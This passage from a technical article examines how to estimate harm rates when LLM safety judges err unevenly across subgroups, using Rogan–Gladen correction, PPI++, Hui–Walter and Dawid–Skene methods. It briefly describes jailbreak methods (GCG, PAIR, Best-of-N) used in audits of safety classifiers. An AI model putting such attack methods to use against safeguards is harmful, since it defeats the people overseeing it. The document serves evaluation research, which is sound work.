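In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. The scoring rubric had no category for such faults, so the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes could make a conversation fail, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate's sensitivity to the defects that people found was therefore close to zero, and so was its $J$.

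Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flagged rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human labels, which is right only if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity. If a judge is known to catch 80% of harmful responses and it flags none of 100, a true harm rate above 3.7% is unlikely. A tester can estimate the sensitivity by passing a few dozen responses already known to be harmful through the whole pipeline, up to the output that the developer reads, and counting how many are flagged.

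## When the judge errs differently in different subgroups

Using one set of gold labels for all subgroups in the Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in each. In the running example, the judge flagged 20% of responses in subgroup E and 32% in G. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the formula gives true harm rates of 20% and 36%. But suppose the judge raises more false alarms on G's topic, so that its specificity there is only 80%. If 20% of responses in G are harmful, the judge correctly flags 0.80 × 20% = 16% of all responses and wrongly flags 0.20 × 80% = 16%, for the same total of 32%. E and G would then have the same true harm rate, and the gap in their flag rates would come entirely from the extra false alarms in G.

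Judge error whose rates differ between the subgroups being compared is called differential error. It can create a gap, hide one or reverse one:

| True rate in E | True rate in G | Flagged rate in E | Flagged rate in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 36% | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| 30% | 20% | 27.5% | 32% |

Neither more prompts nor shrinkage would help, because differences that the judge creates look like true variance between subgroups.

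### How large a gap the judge can reverse

With $\theta$ for the true harm rate, the judge's net error in subgroup $g$ is false alarms minus misses:

$$b_g = (1-Sp_g)(1-\theta_g) - (1-Se_g)\,\theta_g.$$

The gap in flagged rates equals the true gap plus $b_G - b_E$. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, points out that a judge's good overall score does not usefully limit the size of $b_G - b_E$.

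Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the same error in a way that shows when a gap changes sign. Applied to E and G, it reads

$$X_G - X_E = J_E(\theta_G - \theta_E) + \delta, \qquad \delta = (Se_G - Se_E)\,\theta_G + (Sp_E - Sp_G)(1-\theta_G).$$

The first term is the true gap, shrunk by Youden's $J$ as before. The second is the effect of unequal error rates, here 12 points. Since $J_E$ is 0.75, the judge can make E look less harmful when it is actually more harmful by less than 12/0.75 = 16 points. When harm is rare, $\delta$ is nearly equal to the difference in specificity, so a false alarm rate that is 5 points higher in one subgroup adds almost 5 points to its flagged rate.

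A judge can be equally accurate in two subgroups and still distort the comparison between their harm rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each with a true harm rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge flags 46% of one system's responses and 60% of the other's. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first system, and 90% and 70% for the second. $J$ is 0.60 for both, so comparing $J$ alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Their example compares systems, but the algebra is the same for subgroups of prompts. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak method.

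### Evidence that the errors depend on the prompts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of four safety judges against more than 6,000 human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and using four kinds of attack. GCG and GCG-REINFORCE add an optimized string of text to the request. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered versions and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. People scored the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

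To compare attacks and models, the researchers balanced the data so that half the responses in every combination were harmful. Random guessing would then be right half the time, and accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's correctly, giving a $J$ of −0.10 and 0.16. Another judge, JailJudge, scores each response. On Llama's responses, the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was 48% under GCG-REINFORCE and 64% under GCG, so changing the cut-off for flagging a response wouldn't have helped much.

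Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. The judges' accuracy also varied widely between requests. It averaged 53% or 57% over all 100 requests (the paper gives both figures) and 70% over the 41 easiest. Part of that difference is regression to the mean, because the researchers chose the 41 using the judges' accuracy in the same data. Accuracy also varied between harm categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, but the paper plots it without giving numbers.

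In the audit, people labelled only the responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This left out nearly all plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the results do not give any judge's overall sensitivity or specificity on an ordinary test. If such a set contains only 5% of all harmless responses, a judge that is wrong about half of those and right about all the others has an overall specificity of 97.5%. In the earlier comparison of four judges, which did not have this restriction, a HarmBench classifier had a $J$ of 0.81.

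The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of labels, 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. It describes the set as containing 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those counts imply the opposite percentages. The harmful share was probably about 22%. It can't have been 78%, because the paper reports fewer responses at each higher score.

Even so, correcting for the judge's errors changed how the attacks ranked in one case from the audit. Best-of-N had the highest flagged rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's flagged rate by the judge's precision for that attack. This was probably because Best-of-N's thousands of tries had also produced false alarms.

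Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only the style of the responses. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. When people labelled the rewritten responses, they agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The story versions affected the four judges differently:

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
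|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Many attacks ask for harmful content as a story, so a test could have one subgroup of stories and another of plain responses. If 20% of responses were harmful in both, the HarmBench classifier would flag 24% of the stories and 35% of the plain responses. LLaMA Guard would flag 34% of the stories and 29% of the plain responses, making the stories look worse. The change in LLaMA Guard's false alarms comes from only three responses and could be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses out of 50 when they were written as stories, which is much harder to explain by chance.

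Evidence on language and harm category is less direct. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, checked 400 of GPT-4o's safety judgments and found 33 unsafe responses marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe. The judge's harm rate for those 400 would be 4.5 points too low, but the paper's error analysis does not break the errors down by language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed much more on violence than on another category, so some of them probably err more in one category than in the other.

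A judge can also err differently across subgroups because it penalizes a harmless habit that is more common in some of them. Li compared two customer-service agents whose success could be checked in a database. One judge scored the worse agent higher, despite a true gap of nine points, because it penalized a way of following procedure that did not affect success. A safety judge could similarly mistake cautious but detailed answers for harmful ones, and such answers may be much more common on some topics than on others.

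### What happens when subgroups share one set of error rates

Suppose a tester estimates $Se$ and $Sp$ on one set of responses and uses them to correct subgroup $g$, where the judge's real error rates are $Se_g$ and $Sp_g$. In a large sample, the corrected rate is wrong by

$$\frac{(Se_g - Se)\,\theta_g + (Sp - Sp_g)(1-\theta_g)}{J}, \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1.$$

Fiedler derives this formula for comparing models. The numerator is the mismatch between the error rates, and dividing by $J$ magnifies it. In subgroup G, the mismatch of 12 points becomes an error of 16 points. If the judge's $J$ were 0.30, the same mismatch would produce an error of 40 points.

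Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, and a judge decided whether it led to the right answer without seeing the model's final choice. Here a positive label means a correct answer instead of a harmful one. For a single judge, Gemma 4 31B, assessing a single model, Gemma 3, the error rates depended heavily on the subject:

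| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ | 95% interval for $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Law | 77% | 62% | 0.39 | 0.30–0.49 |
| Engineering | 48% | 89% | 0.37 | 0.27–0.46 |
| Biology | 75% | 44% | 0.18 | 0.03–0.34 |

The judge had nearly the same $J$ in law and engineering but made very different errors. In engineering it rejected about half of the correct answers, while in law it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

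We can also use these figures to check a comparison between subjects, which is the closest match to a comparison between subgroups. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology questions and 73.8% of the mathematics questions correctly, a 2.8-point lead for biology. The judge accepted 66.7% of its answers in biology and 71.0% in mathematics, which makes biology look 4.3 points worse. Correcting both subjects with the judge's error rates in mathematics gives 67.1% for biology and 73.8% for mathematics. The correction is almost exactly right for mathematics, but biology now looks 6.7 points worse. A tester who had collected gold labels only in mathematics would therefore still have ranked the subjects in the wrong order after the correction, and by a wider margin.

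Fiedler's own comparisons are between the two models within a subject. He estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might reuse labels from an older model. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The results with two different judges were:

| Estimate of Gemma 3 minus Qwen, biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
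|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction gave wrong results for both judges, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates avoided this false certainty but gave intervals about 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was too large.

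In biology, the judges' $J$ differed significantly between the two models, which was a clear warning. In mathematics, $J$ did not differ significantly and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction gave differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, and both intervals again excluded zero. Failing to find a significant difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that the rates are close enough to use a shared correction. In law, with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw difference was almost exactly right because two large errors happened to cancel, and the shared correction made the estimate less accurate.

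Li found a similar problem when comparing versions of coding agents. Correcting a new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of that increase occurs because the correction also divides sampling noise by $J$.

### Gold labels in every subgroup

The remedy is to collect gold labels in each subgroup the tester wants to compare. Reviewers should label a random sample of the responses the judge labelled in the test, including those it passed, because labels from an unusual sample can be very misleading. When Crayton audited a scorer on deliberately difficult responses, its precision for one type of prompt was 63%, compared with 97% on a balanced sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes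 how reviewers at Pinterest check a subsample drawn by the same probability design as the daily measurement, because the judge's error rates on a convenient set may differ from those on the content users see.

A few dozen labels per subgroup say very little about sensitivity. If reviewers label 50 responses in a subgroup where 10% are harmful, they can expect 5 harmful responses and 45 harmless ones. For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the standard errors are

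$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{5}} = 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{45}} = 0.03.$$

The standard error is 18 percentage points for sensitivity and 3 for specificity. With five harmful responses, the estimated sensitivity can only be a multiple of 20%, and in a third of such samples it would be 100%. Reducing the standard error of the sensitivity to 5 points would take 64 harmful responses, which means labeling about 640 randomly chosen responses in each subgroup.

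The tester needs to estimate only the harm rate, not the judge's sensitivity. The table shows the standard error of the estimated harm rate for several ways of using the labels, assuming the judge has labelled an unlimited number of responses in the subgroup.

| Method | Gold labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with the subgroup's own error rates | 50 | 4.6 |
| Average of the gold labels | 50 | 4.2 |
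| PPI++ | 50 | 3.1 |
| Extra labels for flagged responses, then reweighting | 50 | 2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen with pooled error rates | 400, from eight such subgroups | 1.6 |

Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each subgroup does worse than ignoring the judge. Crayton gives an example from a study of whether user pressure makes models invent facts. With 48 labels for each of two types of prompt, the separate correction changed the gap between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. A second language model, used in place of human reviewers, labelled all 600 responses and put the gap at 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Labelling every response was therefore far more informative than correcting the judge with a small sample.

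PPI++ is the better choice once every subgroup has its own randomly sampled labels. The weight it gives the judge can still be estimated from all the subgroups together. A poor weight makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The tester can do slightly better by choosing which responses to label. A judge with these error rates flags 12.5% of the responses, of which 64% are harmful, and passes the rest, of which 2.3% are harmful. Since flagged responses are much less predictable, they deserve more labels than their share. The best division of 50 labels is about 16 flagged responses and 34 passed ones, instead of 6 and 44. The estimate is then

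$$\hat\theta = W\,\hat P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) + (1-W)\,\hat P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{passed}),$$

where $W$ is the subgroup's flagged rate. This is regression calibration with separate probabilities for each subgroup. But in 45% of samples, none of the 34 passed responses would be harmful, and the estimate would assume that the judge misses nothing.

To reduce labeling, a tester could check only the flagged responses, which in the running example means 40 labels instead of 200. Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision in each subgroup, as the researchers did for Best-of-N, gives $Se_g\,\theta_g$, the rate of harm that the judge catches. In the example of E and G, this rate is 16% for both, which removes the false gap. If sensitivity is the same in every subgroup, the ratios between these rates equal the true ratios. If it differs, as it did between stories and plain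 responses, the comparison is still biased, and labeling more flagged responses would not reveal the bias.

Labelling only a few responses in each of many subgroups doesn't establish the judge's error rate in any of them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) drew 185 responses at random from 36 combinations of model and test setting, with five or six in each. This is a sound way to measure the judge's overall accuracy, but a judge that classifies all five responses correctly in one combination could still have an error rate as high as 45% there. If only two subgroups matter for a decision, those two should get most of the labels.

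Some subgroups contain versions of the same requests, such as translations or different attacks on one list of prompts. Reviewers should then label the responses to the same requests in both subgroups, because comparing matched pairs removes much of the noise. The judge helps less with this comparison than with estimating a single rate. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal error rates, Li shows that the judge's contribution is multiplied by $(1-r)/(1-r_e)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the true outcomes in a pair and $r_e$ is the correlation between the judge's errors. In the example above, PPI++ makes 50 labels worth about 93 for estimating one rate. If $r$ is 0.6 and the judge's errors are uncorrelated, 50 labelled pairs are worth only about 67 for estimating the gap between the subgroups. In Li's coding tests, adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval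 by only 5%.

### Pooling error rates as a compromise

Pooling 400 labels from eight subgroups gives the smallest standard error in the table, 1.6 points, but only the methods that use separate labels for each subgroup protect against differential error. If E and G each contributed half of the gold labels for harmless responses, the pooled specificity would be 87.5%, and the corrected rates would be 11% for E and 29% for G. Their average would still be correct, at 20%, but the correction would widen the false gap between them from 12 points to 18.

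Comparing the bias from pooling with the extra noise from separate labels shows how close a subgroup's error rates must be to the pooled ones. In the example with a 10% harm rate, if a subgroup's specificity is one point below the pooled value, its estimated harm rate is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 points too high. Pooling has a smaller typical error than PPI++ only if the subgroup's specificity is within about 2.2 points of the pooled value. With 45 harmless labels, the standard error of the specificity estimate is 3 points, which is too large to show whether the subgroup meets this condition.

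Crayton had the same difficulty. The scorer's false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across six prompt types, but a test for differences between them was not significant (p = 0.11). Crayton calculated that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 292 negative labels per prompt type. The scorer's pooled F1, a common summary of precision and sensitivity, was 0.92 and did not reflect this spread.

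Sensitivity is safer to pool than specificity when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 10%, a 10-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by 12 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by 1.3. A tester could therefore estimate specificity separately in each subgroup, where harmless responses are plentiful, and pool the few harmful responses across subgroups to estimate sensitivity. With the same 50 labels per subgroup, this gives a standard error of about 4.0 points, so PPI++ is still better if the labels are a random sample. Pooling only sensitivity is more useful when the harmful examples come from elsewhere, such as a collection of known jailbreaks, and the judge detects them at about the same rate as the harmful responses in the test.

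Another option is to shrink each subgroup's specificity towards the pooled value. If true specificities varied between subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 points, estimates from 45 harmless responses per subgroup would have a reliability of about 0.70, so each estimate would keep 70% of its distance from the average. But the subgroup where the judge raises by far the most false alarms would get too small a correction and would still look more dangerous than it is.

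### When flagged rates are used to predict incidents

Differential error also affects the regression of deployment incidents on flagged rates. Suppose the judge's specificity varies between subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to the true harm rate. At a harm rate of 20%, this moves flagged rates up or down by about 4 points and accounts for about a tenth of the variance in $X$, the rate at which the judge would flag a subgroup's whole population. This variation weakens the slope as sampling noise does, but repeating the measurements would not reveal it. In the running example, the slope for true harm would be about 0.42 incidents per 10,000 conversations for each percentage point, instead of the 0.38 calculated earlier.

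Regression calibration can correct for judge error rates that differ between subgroups if its gold values are true harm rates that reviewers measured in a random sample of subgroups. This works because the method only needs the average true harm rate among subgroups with a given flagged rate. But among subgroups with the same true harm rate, the judge's errors must be unrelated to incidents. If the developer used the same judge to block responses in deployment, a subgroup where the judge missed many harmful responses would have both a low flagged rate and more incidents, and the corrected slope would be wrong.

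## What several judges can reveal without gold labels

A tester without gold labels can still rerun the test, or have a second and third automatic judge label the same responses. Rerunning the test measures random noise but not the mistakes a judge makes every time. Using several judges can also reveal these consistent mistakes, provided the judges do not all make the same ones.

### What repetition measures

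Rerunning the model on the same prompts shows how much its responses vary, and rerunning the judge on the same responses shows how inconsistent its labels are. Suppose a judge flags 75% of harmful responses every time, passes 15% every time, and is equally likely to flag or pass the other 10%. Its sensitivity is 80%, and two runs would disagree on 5% of the harmful responses. That disagreement gives the tester information about the uncertain group, but the 15% that the judge always passes look just like harmless responses. A judge that always chooses its most likely label would give the same labels on every run, however often it was wrong.

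*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires gold labels or varied phrasings. Varied phrasings still miss an error that the judge makes under all of them, and such errors can be large. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical decisions by AI systems, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the figure under the clinicians' reference standard was 23.5%. Running that judge again would presumably give a figure near 50%.

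Agreement between different judges is only slightly more informative. Judges in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for tool-using models in several languages, gave the same harmful or harmless label to between 95.2% and 97.5% of responses. When two judges disagree, one of them is wrong, so 95.2% agreement means the two judges' average error rate is at least 2.4%. Agreement sets no upper limit on that rate, because both judges could be wrong where they agree. *Lumen-bench* also warns that agreement does not replace calibration against people.

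High agreement can also arise because one label is much more common than the other. Two judges that each flagged a random 5% of responses would agree on 90.5% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports a similar pattern for operational misuse, where the judges' labels mostly matched, but little more often than they would by chance.

### The Hui–Walter method

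In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who had the disease. Their method needs two groups of people with different rates of disease. In a safety test, two judges would label the same responses from two subgroups with different harm rates.

Suppose the true harm rates are 10% and 40%. Judge 1 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and judge 2 has 90% and 85%. If the judges make their mistakes independently, both will flag

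$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.079$$

of the responses in the first subgroup. The same reasoning gives the other frequencies:

| Subgroup | Both flag | Only judge 1 | Only judge 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true rate 10%) | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.729 |
| 2 (true rate 40%) | 0.293 | 0.058 | 0.158 | 0.493 |

Treating judge 2's labels as the truth would make judge 1 look less sensitive than it is. In subgroup 1, most of judge 2's flags are false alarms, and judge 1 flags only 0.079/0.225 = 35% of the responses that judge 2 flags. Judge 1's sensitivity would therefore appear to be 35% instead of 80%.

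The tester sees the frequencies but not the true rates. Each row sums to 1, so it has three free numbers, and the two rows together have six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true harm rates.

To solve for them, write $a_g$ and $b_g$ for the rates at which judges 1 and 2 flag responses in subgroup $g$, and $c_g$ for the rate at which both do. As before, each judge multiplies the true gap between the subgroups by its J:

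$$a_2 - a_1 = J_1(\theta_2 - \theta_1), \qquad b_2 - b_1 = J_2(\theta_2 - \theta_1).$$

Within a subgroup, the judges flag the same response more often than chance would predict, because harmful responses attract flags from both. The excess is

$$c_g - a_g b_g = J_1 J_2\,\theta_g(1-\theta_g).$$

Dividing this excess by the product of the two gaps cancels both judges' J and leaves a ratio that depends only on the true rates:

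$$r_g = \frac{c_g - a_g b_g}{(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1)} = \frac{\theta_g(1-\theta_g)}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}.$$

In the example, both judges' flagged rates differ by 0.225 between the subgroups, and the excesses are 0.0506 and 0.135, so $r_1$ = 1 and $r_2$ = 2.67. Some algebra then gives

$$(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2 = \frac{1}{1+(r_2-r_1)^2+2(r_1+r_2)}, \qquad \theta_1+\theta_2 = 1-(r_2-r_1)(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

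The squared gap is 0.09, so the gap is 0.30 or −0.30. If it is 0.30, the rates sum to 0.50 and must be 10% and 40%. Judge 1's J is then 0.225/0.30 = 0.75. Its false alarm rate is its flagged rate in subgroup 1 minus $J_1\theta_1$, or 0.125 − 0.075 = 5%. Its sensitivity is its false alarm rate plus J, or 0.05 + 0.75 = 80%. The same steps recover judge 2's error rates.

If the gap is −0.30, the true rates are 90% and 60%, and judge 1 has a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 20%. This solution swaps the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" and fits the frequencies equally well. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, choose between the two solutions by checking which one gives valid probabilities, but here both do. The tester therefore has to assume that the judges do better than chance, meaning that J is above zero. Knowing this about one judge is enough,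 because a positive excess implies that J has the same sign for both.

The estimates are much noisier than those from gold labels. With 25 prompts in each subgroup, the large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 10 and 18 percentage points for the two true rates, and it probably understates the errors for such a small test. If people labelled all 50 responses, the standard errors would be 6 and 10 points. Reducing the Hui–Walter standard errors to 1.6 and 2.9 points would take about 1,000 prompts per subgroup. Sampling noise can also produce frequencies that no valid set of rates fits exactly, as Hui and Walter recognized. The tester then has to search numerically for the valid rates that fit best.

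### What the method assumes

The two subgroups must have different true harm rates. If the rates were equal, the second row of the table would repeat the first, leaving three frequencies for five unknowns. If the rates differ only slightly, the tester needs more prompts. For example, if the second subgroup's true rate were 20% instead of 40%, the tester would need about 3.6 times as many to estimate the first subgroup's rate equally well.

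Each judge must also have the same sensitivity and specificity in both subgroups. If judge 1's specificity were 95% in the first subgroup but 85% in the second, the method would estimate the true rates as 12% and 49% instead of 10% and 40%. When there is only one population, Slote and Lee propose splitting it in two with a clustering algorithm. This supplies the missing frequencies, but a cluster with more harm may also be harder to judge.

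The last assumption is that the judges err independently given the truth. Among harmful responses, a miss by one judge must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless responses. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, represent shared mistakes by a covariance $\xi$ between the judges' labels on harmful responses and a covariance $\varepsilon$ on harmless ones. The excess becomes

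$$c_g - a_g b_g = J_1 J_2\,\theta_g(1-\theta_g) + \theta_g\,\xi + (1-\theta_g)\,\varepsilon,$$

which adds two unknowns but no data.

Suppose the judges in the example have the same error rates as before but share as many mistakes as possible. Judge 2 repeats all of judge 1's false alarms, and judge 1 repeats all of judge 2's misses. The method then gives these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
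|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, subgroup 1 | 10% | 13.9% |
| Harm rate, subgroup 2 | 40% | 38.9% |
| Judge 1, sensitivity and specificity | 80%, 95% | 90%, 100% |
| Judge 2, sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 85% | 100%, 90% |

The method counts agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy, even when they agree on a mistake. The gap between the subgroups shrinks only from 30 points to 25, because the judges share mistakes to the same degree in both.

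Shared mistakes distort the estimates far more when they are concentrated in one subgroup. Suppose both subgroups have a true harm rate of 10%, but a fifth of the harmless responses in the second contain detailed, cautious medical advice that both judges always flag. The method would estimate the harm rates as 7% and 26%, and both judges' sensitivities as at least 98%. A tester would have no reason to doubt these figures, since they reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but that test needs more observed frequencies than two judges and two subgroups provide.

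Two judges can also share mistakes just because they find the same responses hard to judge. Say that 5% of harmless responses are hard, and that each judge is wrong about half of these, independently of the other, and right about all the rest. Each judge's false alarm rate is then 2.5%, so the method would give a rate of about 0.06% for harmless responses on which both raise a false alarm. The actual rate would be 1.25%, twenty times as high.

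*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) recommends choosing two classifiers that work on different principles, so that they do not err for the same reasons. A keyword filter and a language model might meet this condition better than two language models would. Subtil and colleagues point out that dependence between tests can also be negative, as when each test detects a different kind of case. Two judges that specialize in different harms could be negatively dependent in this way.

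### Three or more judges

With three judges, one subgroup is enough to estimate the harm rate and the judges' error rates. The judges' labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free frequencies for seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and one harm rate. The tester can analyse each subgroup separately, so the judges' error rates may differ between subgroups. This would remove the problem of differential error if the judges still erred independently within each subgroup.

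The solution again uses the excess agreement between pairs. Write $C_{12}$ for the covariance between the labels of judges 1 and 2, and $T$ for the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flagged rates. If all three judges beat chance, then

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}} = \frac{1-2\theta}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}.$$

All three values of J cancel, and the right side falls steadily as $\theta$ rises, so the ratio determines the harm rate. The ratio is 2.67 at a true harm rate of 10% and 0.41 at 40%.

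Statisticians call these latent class models, because the true class of each response is hidden. The best-known version for human annotators is from Dawid and Skene (1979). Their algorithm can start by treating the majority vote as correct and calculating each judge's error rates against it. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that each response is harmful, recalculates the error rates with these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With the two judges above, for example, a response in subgroup 1 has a 91% probability of being harmful if both judges flag it, 17% if only judge 1 does and 12% if only judge 2 does.

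Adding more judges gives more frequencies than unknowns. With four judges, there are 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, and a tester could use the extra frequencies to look for shared mistakes. But Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models that assume different patterns of dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different error rates, so without gold labels, a good fit is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

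The method also works badly if the judges' errors are strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The truth was the majority label of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

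$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

so the nine models were worth about 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene algorithm chose the right label for 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority vote on one of the three other datasets and no better on the remaining two.

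Choosing models from different developers did not reduce the correlation much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Changing the instructions or adding randomness left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, so ambiguous items could explain only some of the correlation. The task was not a safety test, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety judges.

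### Whether safety judges err independently

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit that compared four judges with human labels, provides the most direct evidence on safety judges. It gives each response an agreement score, which is 1 if the judges are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 harmful requests, the average agreement score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging several judges' own scores also failed to produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

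The researchers also held out one judge at a time and looked at the responses that all the others had misjudged. The held-out judge did far worse on these than on the whole balanced set:

| Held-out judge's overall accuracy | Accuracy where all others failed |
|---|---|
| 54% | 17% |
| 59% | 30% |
| 51% | 23% |

When exactly one of the other judges was right, the held-out judges' accuracy was between 34% and 45%.

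These drops could occur even if the judges' errors were independent given the truth. A judge with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 17% would be right 54% of the time on a balanced set. If the other judges also flagged too much, the responses they all got wrong would be mostly harmless, and this judge would classify only 17% of the harmless ones correctly even if its errors were independent. Ruling this out would require making the same comparison separately for harmful and harmless responses.

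The results for individual requests are harder to reconcile with independence. If judges are almost unanimously wrong on some requests and do much better on others, their error rates must vary together, so an analysis that pools those requests will contain shared mistakes. Kohli did make the comparison within each true class, and found that the nine models were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.4 independent models in every class. A tester should therefore not rely on Hui–Walter or Dawid–Skene estimates from a panel of language models unless some gold labels support them.

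### Using partial knowledge of the judges

If the tester only wants to rank subgroups, weaker assumptions are enough. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies how to rank models by a judge's scores. With yes-or-no labels, a single judge ranks the models correctly in a large enough test if it beats chance and its error rates are the same for every model. The same holds for subgroups if the error rates are the same for every subgroup, because the flagged rate then rises steadily with the true rate.

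The result does not hold for scales with three or more levels, such as "harmless", "partly harmful" and "fully harmful". Opposite true rankings can then produce the same scores under different patterns of judge error, so even unlimited data may not show which ranking is correct. A yes-or-no judge is therefore the better choice for a tester who needs a ranking and has no gold labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of gold labels with many labels from the judge alone. It uses constrained maximum likelihood to find the harm rate and the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate that best explain both sets, while keeping the judge's error rates within preset bounds.

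Their variance formulas show how much it can help to know the judge's error rates. Suppose people label 50 responses, the judge from the running example alone labels another 1,000, and the true harm rate is 20%. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the two sets of labels together would estimate the harm rate as precisely as about 610 gold labels. If the tester had to estimate the error rates from those same 50 gold labels, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 108.

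In practice, Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the gold labels as 75% credible intervals. If the judge flagged 8 of 10 harmful responses, for example, its sensitivity would be restricted to between about 60% and 88%. The gain is modest because these bounds add no outside information. On SafeRLHF, a set of human safety labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group reduced it by over 30% when gold labels were scarce.

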